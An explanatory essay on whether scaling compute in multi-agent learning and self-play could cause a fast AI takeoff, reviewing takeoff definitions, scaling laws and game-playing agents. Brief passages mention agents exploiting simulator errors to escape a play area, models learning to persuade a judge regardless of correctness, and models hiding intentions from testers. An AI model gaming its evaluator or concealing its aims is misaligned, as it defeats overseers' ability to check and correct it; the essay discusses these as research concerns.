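# Could scaling up compute and data in multi-agent learning cause a fast AI takeoff?

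## What is a fast takeoff, and what is multi-agent learning?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about whether it would last decades, years or days. Part of the disagreement concerns learning agents, which are programs that choose actions and improve based on the results. Developers may soon give these agents ten to a thousand times more computing power and data. Some forecasters fear that the agents' abilities would then rise faster than governments, companies and safety researchers could respond.

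### Speed and jumps

Davidson (2023), in *Takeoff speeds report*, asks how long it would take to get from significantly capable AI to billions of AGIs. Davidson defines an AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system or collection of systems that can do virtually every cognitive task a human can. Takeoff would be fast if this transition took a month and slow if it took fifty years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "fast" more narrowly, for takeoffs lasting minutes to days. A workable definition between these two is that a takeoff is fast if it lasts months or less, or if institutions cannot respond while it is happening.

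Davidson also distinguishes the takeoff of capabilities from the takeoff of impact. Regulation could keep very capable systems out of the economy for decades, so that capabilities rise quickly while daily life changes slowly. Impact could also take off faster than capabilities if businesses adopt each new system more quickly than the last.

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on impact. Takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling within some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.) Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% today, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would look extraordinary. But the world would get some years of obvious upheaval before the most extreme growth began. History mostly fits the slow pattern.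 *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, found only two apparent exceptions in estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, both before 3000 BC, where the records are thin.

The test is weak because output can lag well behind ability, and Davidson grants that the economic signs may appear only after dangerous capabilities exist. The word "slow" is also misleading. The essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that people use it to mean "smooth", although a smooth takeoff could well take less calendar time than an abrupt one.

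Progress is smooth when it has no jumps, which are gains in ability well above what the earlier trend predicted. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same gain. Computer chess made a jump of a little over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare in any technology, and AI Impacts had verified only around five such jumps. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, treats continuity as a measure of how surprising progress is, separate from its speed.

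Growth can be fast without any jump. An ability that doubles every month follows a predictable curve, yet it grows about four-thousandfold in a year. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. Evidence against jumps is therefore weak evidence against a fast takeoff.

### Good's intelligence explosion

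The classic reason to expect a fast takeoff comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Researchers now call this loop, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, recursive self-improvement.

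Good had sketched the idea six years earlier, in a 1959 passage that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) quotes at length. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it neared some critical size. If so, there would be little warning, because the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many.

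Good's argument implies that machines would keep designing better machines, but it doesn't establish how quickly. If the first machine takes a year to design its successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before, the whole series takes less than two years, however many generations it has. If improvements instead get harder to find, and each generation takes twice as long as the one before, the tenth takes 512 years. Good's premises are compatible with both. AI Impacts adds that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough, or far enough, to dominate the world, so anyone who expects this one to do so needs a specific reason. Forecasters now most often cite the growth of computing power as that reason.

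### Training, compute and scaling laws

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which contain billions of adjustable numbers. Training is the process that sets those numbers. A language model trains on text, which is its data. It predicts the next word, and training shifts its numbers slightly to make the correct word more likely next time. An agent can also learn by reinforcement. It tries an action and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely.

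Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a system. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as one multiplication. In Davidson's example, an A100 chip rents for a dollar an hour and performs about 10^14 FLOP per second. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*, a summary of the assessment by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). At the rate in Davidson's example, a run of that size would take one A100 about 32,000 years, or just under four months for 100,000 of them working together perfectly.

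An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a run of 10^28 FLOP is two orders of magnitude larger than one of 10^26.

AI progress depends on algorithms as well as chips, and programmers keep finding ways to get the same result with less arithmetic. Effective compute combines both kinds of progress in one measure. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* define it as compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If a new method reaches the old test score with a third of the FLOP, a data centre's effective compute triples without any new chips. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of progress beyond human level, estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year.

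A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates performance to compute, data or model size. Many are power laws, in which each tenfold increase in the input cuts the error by the same percentage. For example, if that percentage were ten, an error of 3.0 would fall to 2.7 with ten times the compute and to 2.43 with a hundred times. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the last and reduces the error by slightly less. Genewein and colleagues find that such laws have predicted performance well over limited ranges, with some known failures. But the laws only forecast a score, and a small fall in error might mean a trivial or an important change in what a system can do.

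### Agents that train one another, and agents that work together

"Multi-agent learning" covers two things. The older one is multi-agent training, in which agents learn by competing or cooperating with other agents that are also learning. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates its appeal with a board game. A solitary player places black stones on a 19 by 19 grid to enclose as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge, and a learner who has found it has nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

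As the Go player's opponent improves, it poses harder problems, so nobody has to design them. Leibo and colleagues call the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum. Its best-known form is self-play, in which an agent learns against copies or past versions of itself and so always meets an opponent of about its own strength. TD-Gammon learned backgammon this way in the 1990s, and AlphaZero later learned chess, shogi and Go. This matters for the takeoff question because more compute means more games, and the games are the training data. But Leibo and colleagues claim only that the challenges grow more complex under certain conditions. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, two learners can cycle through the same strategies forever.

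The newer meaning is a team of agents, made up of several running copies of trained models that divide up a task or work on it together. Such teams are easy to enlarge because a developer can copy a trained system exactly, including its memory. The copies can also share what they learn faster than any human organisation could. Genewein and colleagues mention teams that search for new uses of existing drugs by holding tournaments between competing hypotheses. Running more copies doesn't make any one copy cleverer, but the group may solve problems that no member could solve alone.

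A team's output can be used to train the next agents, which connects the two meanings of multi-agent learning. AlphaZero shows the principle on a small scale. Its neural network suggests promising moves, a search looks ahead to find better ones, and the network trains on the resulting games, so the next search starts from a stronger network. A team of language-model agents could do something similar with proofs or software. The team uses a lot of compute on hard problems, a checker keeps the solutions that work, and developers train a successor on them. The successor can then do quickly what took the team a long time. Teams can also write the simulators and practice tasks in which the next agents compete. Genewein and colleagues think weak versions of such loops already exist.

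In Go, the rules make it easy to determine the winner without error, which is not true of most work. A proof checker comes close to this in mathematics. But the only reliable way to evaluate a business plan or an idea for training a better model may be a slow and expensive trial. Genewein and colleagues warn that self-improvement could stall or degenerate if methods for evaluating systems do not improve as quickly as the systems themselves.

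### The worry in four steps

With these terms in place, the case for concern runs as follows.

1. The compute available to AI grows by orders of magnitude within a few years.
2. Learning agents turn that compute into data and skill, by training against one another and by working in teams whose output trains their successors.
3. Skilled agents speed up AI research, so that the next increase in compute goes further.
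4. Improvements arrive closer and closer together, and people have less time to notice a problem and correct it.

The speed of a takeoff depends heavily on how much AI ability improves with more compute. Genewein and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. If each fixed gain in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, exponential growth in effective compute produces only steady progress. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, it also grows exponentially. Help from AI in research could make growth faster still by causing the growth rate itself to rise.

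None of the four steps requires a jump, though an overhang could add one. An overhang is existing compute that developers could immediately use for a new method. Training a system takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so the machines that trained the first human-level system could run a great many copies as soon as training ended. AI Impacts doubts that this alone would cause a jump in the supply of machine intelligence, because nearly all software can be copied easily. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers in a week, but each of those computers already had a slightly worse one. Similarly, unless the new AI system is far better than its predecessor, its copies merely replace copies of a system nearly as good. Easy copying can still amplify a jump that has some other cause. AI Impacts' argument is therefore weaker if developers find a method that is suddenly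 much better, since the hardware to use it would already exist.

### Why the speed matters for safety

Developers currently make AI systems safer largely by fixing faults after they are found. CeSIA gives the example of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Users find a jailbreak, and the developer fixes it in the next version. This approach depends on future systems having faults similar to those of current ones, and on developers having enough time to fix them before the next system arrives.

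Davidson expects safety work to be especially valuable when researchers can do it on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are too weak to do great harm. A sudden jump in capability would make the weaker systems less like the dangerous ones. If a system gains abilities that no earlier one had, a clean test result on its predecessor is poor evidence about it. For example, researchers can't practice catching a model that hides its intentions by testing one that is unable to hide them. A faster takeoff would also shorten the period in which the weaker systems are the most capable in existence. If the successor arrives in three years, researchers can study the weaker system, publish, argue and try again, but if it arrives in three weeks, they may not have finished the first round of tests. There would also be less time for clear warning signs to appear and for governments to act on them.

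Shah and colleagues, who set out Google DeepMind's approach to safety, build their plans around this difference. They assume that general abilities will not leap far ahead when compute and research effort rise gradually, which lets them test their methods on each generation before the next. They do not assume any limit on how quickly one generation follows another in calendar time, because they find it plausible that automated research will accelerate itself. They therefore plan to give AI systems a growing share of the safety work, so that checking speeds up along with development. People would then have to rely on the judgement of these systems, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the systems' work becomes harder to supervise as their abilities exceed those of their overseers.

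## Why might agents that train one another improve suddenly with more compute?

A program that learns a fixed task from a fixed set of examples eventually either masters the task or learns all it can from the examples. Extra compute doesn't help much after that. Agents that train against one another might escape both limits, so some forecasters expect them to gain unusually much from extra compute. The reasoning has four steps.

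1. The opponents are the task, so an agent faces harder tasks as its opponents improve.
2. Agents get their experience by playing, so more compute produces more data.
3. More compute therefore lifts both limits at once.
4. Some strategies become available only after agents have mastered earlier ones, so a long stretch with little visible progress can end abruptly.

Most of the evidence comes from game-playing systems that DeepMind and OpenAI built between 2017 and 2023.

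### Opponents that keep pace

AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, learned Go from random moves without seeing a single human game. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), give the details of the loop between network and search that AlphaZero later used. The neural network looks at a position and produces a probability p for each move and a number v, between −1 and 1, that predicts who will win. A search then explores 1,600 continuations, spending most of its effort on moves that the network rates highly, and arrives at its own probabilities π. These usually favour stronger moves than p does. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network to reduce

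(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty against overfitting. The first term shrinks as the network's forecast approaches the real result, and the second as its first guesses approach the conclusions of the search. The next games use the adjusted network, so both players get stronger together.

In 2016 an earlier program, AlphaGo Lee, defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training, and beat it 100–0 after 72 hours and 4.9 million games. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days on 29 million games and won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had learned partly from human games.

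Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on expert human games. That network was stronger at first and better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program overtook it within a day. The expert games only helped at the start, while the self-taught program always had an opponent as good as itself.

### Play as a source of data

A Go program can keep generating training games by playing itself, but each game takes compute. AlphaGo Zero spent about 0.4 seconds on each move. At 150 moves a game, its 4.9 million games would have taken more than nine years if played one after another. To finish in three days, it had to play about 1,100 games at a time.

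Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* reported that AlphaGo Zero had four processors and its predecessor had 48. These figures count the chips the finished programs used to play their match, not the chips used to train them. The same article quotes David Silver, the project's lead researcher, saying that algorithms matter much more than data or computation. He is partly right. On one fixed set of games, a newer network design added over 600 points to the program's Elo rating, and merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more. (A 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.) But the improved algorithm still needed millions of games to learn from.

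OpenAI tested scale more directly with OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. Two teams of five fight over a map that neither can see in full, and each player makes about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute match. Researchers had generally believed that such long games would require fundamentally new methods. OpenAI concluded that people had underrated existing methods, at least when run at sufficient scale.

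*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a single training run that lasted ten months and used about 7 × 10^22 FLOP. The agent played its current self in 80% of games and older versions in the rest. In August 2018, after about 10,000 years of simulated play, it lost to professional teams. In April 2019, after 45,000 years, or four and a half times as much experience, it beat the world champions 2–0 and won 99.9% of its games against the August version. The developers also changed the model and the training between those dates, so the added experience may not explain all of the improvement.

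However, adding compute sped up training less than proportionally. Berner and colleagues multiplied the batch size by eight, so each update drew on eight times as much play. Training then reached a given skill level about 2.5 times sooner, so the total compute needed to get there roughly tripled. They measured this early in training and suspected that the benefit would grow later, when the problem became harder.

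The agents also needed fresh games. Learning from each sample two or three times instead of once could halve the speed of training, and using each sample eight times could stop the agent from ever becoming competent. In a run that lasted months, even a few minutes' delay between playing a game and learning from it slowed training significantly. Agents therefore can't stockpile games and keep learning from them. More compute does ease both limits, as the third step claims, but it has to be split between playing and learning.

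After settling on a design, OpenAI trained a second agent from scratch with about a fifth of the compute, and it won over 98% of its games against the first. The original run had needed so much compute partly because the developers kept changing the agent and the game's rules during training. This matters for takeoff speed because developers whose first success is slow and takes a lot of compute can learn from it how to succeed again with much less.

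### Strategies that open up late

The best evidence for sudden change comes from a game of hide-and-seek. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) placed small teams of hiders and seekers in a simulated area with walls, ramps and movable boxes. The hiders gained a point whenever all of them were out of sight and lost one whenever a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers' scores were the reverse. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place but earned nothing for doing so. Six strategies appeared one after another.

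| Games played so far | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the area |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
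| Later | Hiders lock every box before they build |

Each strategy was worth learning only because of the one before it. Seekers have no use for a ramp until hiders have built a shelter, and hiders have no reason to lock up ramps until seekers use them. Leibo and colleagues call this process "exploration by exploitation". An agent that always takes the best action it knows would normally stop discovering anything new. But when its opponents change, its best action changes too, so it reaches unfamiliar situations without trying to explore.

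Baker and colleagues had expected the locked ramps to be the final stage, and no new strategy appeared for about 270 million more games, more than twice as many as the whole sequence had taken before that. Then the seekers began riding boxes, which worked because the simulator let an agent push itself along while standing on a box it was holding. Anyone judging the agents by the long quiet period would have predicted no further change.

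Compute also determined whether the sequence happened at all. With a batch size of 64,000, agents reached the ramp-locking stage in 34 hours. With 32,000 they needed only slightly more games, but with 16,000 or 8,000 training never converged. A laboratory that could run only the smaller batches might well have concluded that the method didn't work, then seen it succeed after increasing the batch size two- or fourfold. However, this is one environment with one set of training settings, and different settings might have made the smaller batches work.

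Overall skill usually rises more evenly than individual skills do. AlphaGo Zero's rating climbed smoothly throughout training, even though it learned some skills at odd times. For example, it mastered much subtler ideas before it learned "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners study early. OpenAI Five's rating did bend sharply upwards late in training, but Berner and colleagues attribute this partly to testing old versions of the agent under rules that those versions had not trained on. Ratings, and the scaling laws that researchers fit to them, average over many skills, so a strategy that nobody expected can appear suddenly while the curve stays steady.

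Progress in self-play is also hard to see from win rates, because an agent that plays itself wins about half its games whether or not it is improving. In hide-and-seek, the hiders' score kept falling even after they had discovered the defence against box-riding, probably because small teams often lacked the time to lock every box. To find out what the agents had learned, the researchers had to look at how the agents were using the objects.

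### Cycles, forgetting and ceilings

Leibo and colleagues expect complexity to grow only under demanding conditions. If a game has few possible strategies, the players should settle into an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy. Forgetting can also cause cycles like those in rock-paper-scissors, because an old strategy works again once agents no longer know how to beat it. Leibo and colleagues ask whether autocurricula will produce enough variety to drive AI research and answer "perhaps not". They suggest that people escaped the cycles because human culture preserves knowledge for a long time.

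DeepMind ran into these problems with StarCraft II, a war game in which each type of unit is strong against some types and weak against others. *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that neither ordinary self-play nor playing against a mixture of all past versions was enough. DeepMind therefore built a league in which main agents tried to beat everyone, while exploiters tried only to find the main agents' weaknesses. Twelve agents trained together for 44 days, each on 32 specialised chips, and the resulting system ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

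However, AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games, which already made it better than 84% of players. DeepMind thought that the league would have had almost no chance of finding good strategies without this step. An agent has up to 10^26 possible actions at each step, and it must take thousands of steps before it learns whether it has won. More compute lets agents play more games, but they learn little from them if random play never leads to a useful strategy.

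The environment also limits what agents can learn. Baker and colleagues doubted that their version of hide-and-seek left agents anything to discover beyond the six strategies. The skills didn't carry over well to other tasks either. On five new tasks with the same objects, the trained agents did slightly better than untrained ones on three. They learned to build a shelter around an object slightly more slowly than untrained agents, even though hiders had done something similar for millions of games.

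Training in a richer world helps agents learn to adapt to new tasks. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team built a simulated 3D environment with more than 10^40 possible tasks. Each task has a goal and its own rules, some of them hidden. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into other objects when they come close together. The agent, AdA, gets several attempts at a task and has to work out the rules from what it remembers of earlier attempts. It trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks for 100 billion steps. On 30 new tasks, it improved from one attempt to the next about as quickly as human players did.

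AdA's scores rose with the size of its network, roughly following a power law, with no sudden jump. Training on a pool of 25 billion tasks worked better than training on one of 200 million, especially for larger networks. Enlarging the network helped less when the tasks were too simple. AdA also failed at a puzzle that required using one object as a tool to move another, which almost never came up in training.

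Most of these results had little to do with opponents. AdA trained mainly alone, while software kept choosing the tasks on which AdA had the most room to improve. Agents trained this way did far better than agents given random tasks. This suggests that much of the benefit of self-play comes from having tasks of the right difficulty, which opponents are only one way to supply. If so, another automatic source of well-chosen tasks might turn compute into skill as well as multi-agent training does, and it would raise the same concern about fast improvement.

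### Self-play for language models

Language models have already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so their first attempts at a problem are far from random, as AlphaStar's were after it learned from human games. Self-play could build on what language models already know and also ease the shortage of new human text.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea with three text games: noughts and crosses, a tiny form of poker and a simple negotiation. A model with four billion parameters played both sides, wrote out its reasoning before each move and learned only from who won. After 400 updates on eight graphics chips, its average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although the games contained no test questions. Training the model instead to copy 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised its average only to 39.7%.

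Liu and colleagues also tested whether the opponent has to keep improving. When the model trained against a fixed opponent, one of Google's Gemini models, its win rate rose from 0 to 62.5%, but its progress levelled off once it had found weaknesses to exploit. When it trained against itself, it kept winning just over half its games and gained more on the reasoning tests. Some habits carried over from the games to the mathematics. Late in training, the model reasoned case by case in 72% of the games examined and 71% of the mathematical solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions.

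The gains were much smaller for models that had already received more training. A version of Meta's Llama tuned to follow instructions gained 2.0 points, and a DeepSeek model already trained to reason gained 1.4. Some of the larger gains may therefore come from skills that the raw models already had and that other training would also have brought out.

The method is also fragile. One seat in a game often has an advantage, such as moving first. Liu and colleagues subtract each seat's average result from the result of each game, so that winning from the better seat earns less credit. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its test scores fell.

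The experiment doesn't show what would happen with a hundred times the compute. Noughts and crosses can't keep producing harder problems, since perfect play always ends in a draw and many children work out how to play perfectly. A model that writes its own problems has more room to improve. In Absolute Zero, another 2025 method, a model invents short programming tasks and solves them, and the computer checks the answers by running the code.

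By 2026, exact checking had spread well beyond games. Genewein and colleagues mention a batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can verify. They think developers may get past the shortage of human data fairly smoothly by training on experience that AI systems generate in simulation and in the real world. Proof checkers make this more plausible for mathematics. But the manuscripts are not evidence for self-play in particular, since a single model can learn from a proof checker without an opponent.

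### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

People have disagreed since 2017 about how much these systems reveal about takeoff. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson had argued years earlier about "foom", a takeoff so fast that one AI project leaves everyone else behind. Hanson expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialised parts from many companies. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) saw AlphaGo Zero as evidence against this. A single laboratory had built it with a simpler design than earlier versions, and it played better than they did without using centuries of human Go knowledge.

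Yudkowsky also stressed how quickly Go programs improved. Within about two years, they went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. DeepMind (2017) puts the first AlphaGo at an Elo rating of about 3,100 and AlphaGo Zero at over 5,000, a gap at which the weaker program would almost never win. No program had redesigned itself to achieve this, so Yudkowsky concluded that gains that look like foom could come before recursive self-improvement began. He granted that Go is a closed system that allows self-play and that AlphaGo was not a general intelligence, but AlphaGo Zero learned in three days what had taken people centuries.

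Hanson replied that Go is narrow, whereas his question was whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across nearly all the tasks in an economy. Computer science has long produced simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and Hanson regarded AlphaGo Zero as another such tool. He argued that broad systems are complicated and that most of their value comes from many small improvements. He said he would change his mind if he saw a dataset of software projects in which some kinds of AI showed unusually broad and abrupt gains.

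The later game-playing systems partly support each of them. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi, using only the rules of each game, so the method wasn't specific to Go. But all three are board games in which both players can see the whole position. Messier games needed more human help. OpenAI Five relied on a hand-designed reward and could play only 17 of Dota's 117 characters, while AlphaStar needed human games to imitate.

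Language models have since made Hanson's position harder to defend, because one fairly simple method now works for mathematics, programming and conversation. But several companies have built models of similar strength, which fits his expectation that no single team would get far ahead.

Paul Christiano, who proposed the economic test for a slow takeoff, instead attributed the leap in Go to DeepMind bringing staff and chips to a small field. He argued that progress is slow early in a field because few people and little money go into it, so a large investor can produce a sudden leap by making all the easy improvements at once. Where many well-funded teams already compete, they have made the easy improvements, and progress comes in smaller and more frequent steps.

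If Christiano is right, the leap in Go is a poor guide to mainstream AI development, which is better funded than almost any other technology, but it could still be a good guide to neglected methods within it. Liu and colleagues used eight chips, while the largest training runs of the time used many thousands. If self-play for language models worked at scale, a developer could move a thousand times more compute to it within weeks. The size of this possible increase depends on how much self-play the leading laboratories already do, and they publish few details of their training.

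Go and Dota also have exact simulators. OpenAI Five averaged 250 years of experience a day because thousands of copies of the game could run at once. Nobody can run 250 years of clinical trials in a day, and simulated patients are only as accurate as the biology used to build them. The rules of both games also determine who wins. If two models wrote rival research plans, a third could judge them, but the two would learn to write whatever persuades the judge, whether or not it is correct.

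### Twelve more orders of magnitude

In his 2021 essay *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagined that computers had suddenly become a trillion times faster in 2020 and asked what researchers could have built with the ideas they already had. Training the language model GPT-3 had taken about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so the imaginary budget is about 10^35 FLOP. The question was meant to separate two beliefs. Anyone who thinks that even this much compute would not be enough must believe that AI still lacks some important idea, while anyone who thinks it would be plenty should expect large effects from much smaller increases.

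Kokotajlo sketched several projects and thought at least one would probably lead to transformative AI. In one, a vastly larger relative of AlphaStar learns from text and a huge collection of video games. Another is simulated evolution, in which artificial creatures compete and reproduce in a virtual world until some become intelligent. This is a pure form of multi-agent training, because the creatures are one another's environment and nobody has to decide in advance what they should learn.

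Even a trillionfold increase in compute might not be enough to rerun all of evolution. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated that the nervous systems of all our ancestors had performed the equivalent of about 10^41 FLOP, a million times the amount Kokotajlo considered. Experimenters could take shortcuts that nature lacked, such as breeding directly for intelligence, as people bred dogs for herding, or beginning with networks that have already learned to see and move. But Cotra's figure leaves out the compute needed to simulate the world around the creatures, and the hide-and-seek experiment suggests that the quality of that world would matter a great deal. Baker and colleagues' agents were very good at exploiting small errors in the simulated physics. Some hiders even escaped from the play area, using boxes as shields. Agents trained with a trillion times the compute would find far more of these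 errors, and might get very good at surviving in a faulty simulation without learning much that works outside it.

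## How does skill grow with compute when agents learn by playing each other?

In most games researchers have tested, an agent's rating rises by a fairly constant number of points each time its training compute goes up tenfold. The evidence comes from smaller experiments in which researchers trained many agents with different amounts of compute and compared them. AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI Five can't show this pattern by themselves, because each was a single huge project. Ratings are logarithmic, so win rates can change quickly even when ratings rise steadily.

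### From ratings to a power law

Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo designed for chess, turn the gap between two players into a forecast of the result. If player i has rating r_i and player j has rating r_j, then i's expected score is

E_i = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings expect 0.5 each, and a player with a 400-point lead expects about 0.91.

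The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each player a strength γ instead:

E_i = γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j)

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) compare a match to a lottery. Each player holds tickets in proportion to its strength, and one draw picks the winner. A player with three tickets beats a player with one 75% of the time.

Both formulas give the same forecasts if r = 400 log10(γ), so 400 rating points correspond to ten times the strength. Now suppose that a player's rating rises by c points whenever its compute C grows tenfold, so that r = c log10(C) plus a constant. Dividing by 400 and undoing the logarithm gives

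γ ∝ C^a, where a = c/400

The constant multiplies every player's strength equally, so it cancels out of any forecast. Putting C^a in place of γ leaves

E_i = 1 / (1 + (C_j/C_i)^a)

A straight line on a chart of Elo against the logarithm of compute therefore means that playing strength grows as a power of compute. The exponent a determines how much an advantage in compute raises an agent's chance of winning. If a is 1, an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins two games in three.

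### Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros (2022) set out this derivation in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* and tested it by training AlphaZero on two small games. In Connect Four, players drop tokens into an upright grid and try to line up four, with at most seven moves to choose from each turn. In Pentago, they try to line up five and end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board, so they can have up to 288 moves to choose from. Neumann and Gros varied the width of the networks from 4 to 256 neurons per layer and repeated each training run six times. They then rated pools of 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents.

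When compute was plentiful, playing strength grew as a power of network size, with an exponent of 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. When compute was limited and each network was the best size for its compute budget, strength grew as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.55 in both games. At that exponent, an agent trained with ten times the compute is 220 Elo points stronger and scores about 78% against the original. With twice the compute, it scores about 59%.

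Nearly all of this compute went into playing games, because the network evaluated roughly 2,000 positions during play for each one it trained on. Larger networks learned more from the same number of positions, but making the best use of more compute still required training on more positions.

The exponents also imply how large the network should be. When compute is divided optimally between network size and play, strength grows both as N^0.88, where N is network size, and as C^0.55, so N grows as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.63. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the network about four times larger and use the rest for more play. By this standard, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were up to a hundred times too small for the compute used to train them. If that is right, DeepMind could have trained stronger players with the same chips. But Go and chess are much bigger games, and DeepMind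 used a different kind of network, so Neumann and Gros leave open whether its networks were too small.

Skill stops following the straight line as agents approach perfect play. In Connect Four, larger networks brought no further improvement once agents were within about ten points of a solver program that plays perfectly. Pentago agents also stopped improving near the strength of a benchmark player that used a database of perfect moves.

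### Trading board size against compute in Hex

Hex is a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board. Its difficulty is easy to adjust, since a larger board makes a harder game with the same rules. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and rated 2,800 snapshots of them. With perfect play fixed at zero, the ratings of the best agents followed a line:

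Elo ≈ 510 × log10(compute) − 430 × (board size) − 4,400

An agent loses 430 points when the board grows by one row and one column, and gains 510 points when its compute increases tenfold. It therefore needs 10^(430/510), or about seven, times as much compute to play as well on the larger board. Over the six steps from 3×3 to 9×9, the compute needed grows about 120,000-fold.

Below a certain amount of compute, agents play no better than random, and the trend line doesn't apply. Each step up in board size raises that minimum about fourfold. A developer who gradually increased compute on a large board would see no progress for a while, then steady improvement, then a plateau at perfect play.

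Jones wondered whether performance would spike when an agent discovered a key idea, but found no spikes. Lines fitted to results on small boards predicted the results on larger ones, and the predictions improved as Jones included more boards. At least in Hex, small experiments can show in advance how much compute a harder problem will take before performance starts to improve.

Developers can also trade compute during training for compute during play. On the 9×9 board, an agent with ten times the training compute needed only about a fifteenth of the search per move to play equally well, until the search could not be reduced further. A better-trained agent therefore needs less compute to play at a given level, so the same chips can run more copies of it.

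The Hex line implies an exponent of 510/400, or about 1.3, which is more than twice that for Connect Four and Pentago. An agent with ten times its opponent's compute would then win about 95% of games. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference. They suggest it may be due to the type of game, or to Jones making networks both deeper and wider while they changed only the width. They also warn that different training settings could shift their own exponents. We therefore can't assume that an exponent from one game holds in another.

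### Chess and Go over several decades

Chess and full-sized Go have no known perfect strategy, so programs can keep improving for much longer. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collected records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and Go programs since 1990. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points in chess and 246 in Go, which correspond to exponents of about 0.6. The chess trend covers a hundred-millionfold increase in computing power.

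These figures measure the computing power that programs used while playing, so they are weak evidence about training. Programmers also found better algorithms over the same decades, so a simple correlation between compute and skill can overstate the effect of compute. Thompson and colleagues mention evidence that a modern chess program running on a 1994 personal computer would have matched Garry Kasparov, whom IBM needed a supercomputer to beat.

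Thompson and colleagues describe their result as diminishing returns, because exponential growth in computing power produces only linear gains. They warn that progress will become too expensive if chips stop getting cheaper. Neumann and Gros find the same kind of straight line but describe it as a power law in strength. The two descriptions are compatible because equal steps in Elo multiply the odds of winning by equal amounts. Which one to use depends on whether rating points or odds matter more for the task.

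### Agents that learn alone

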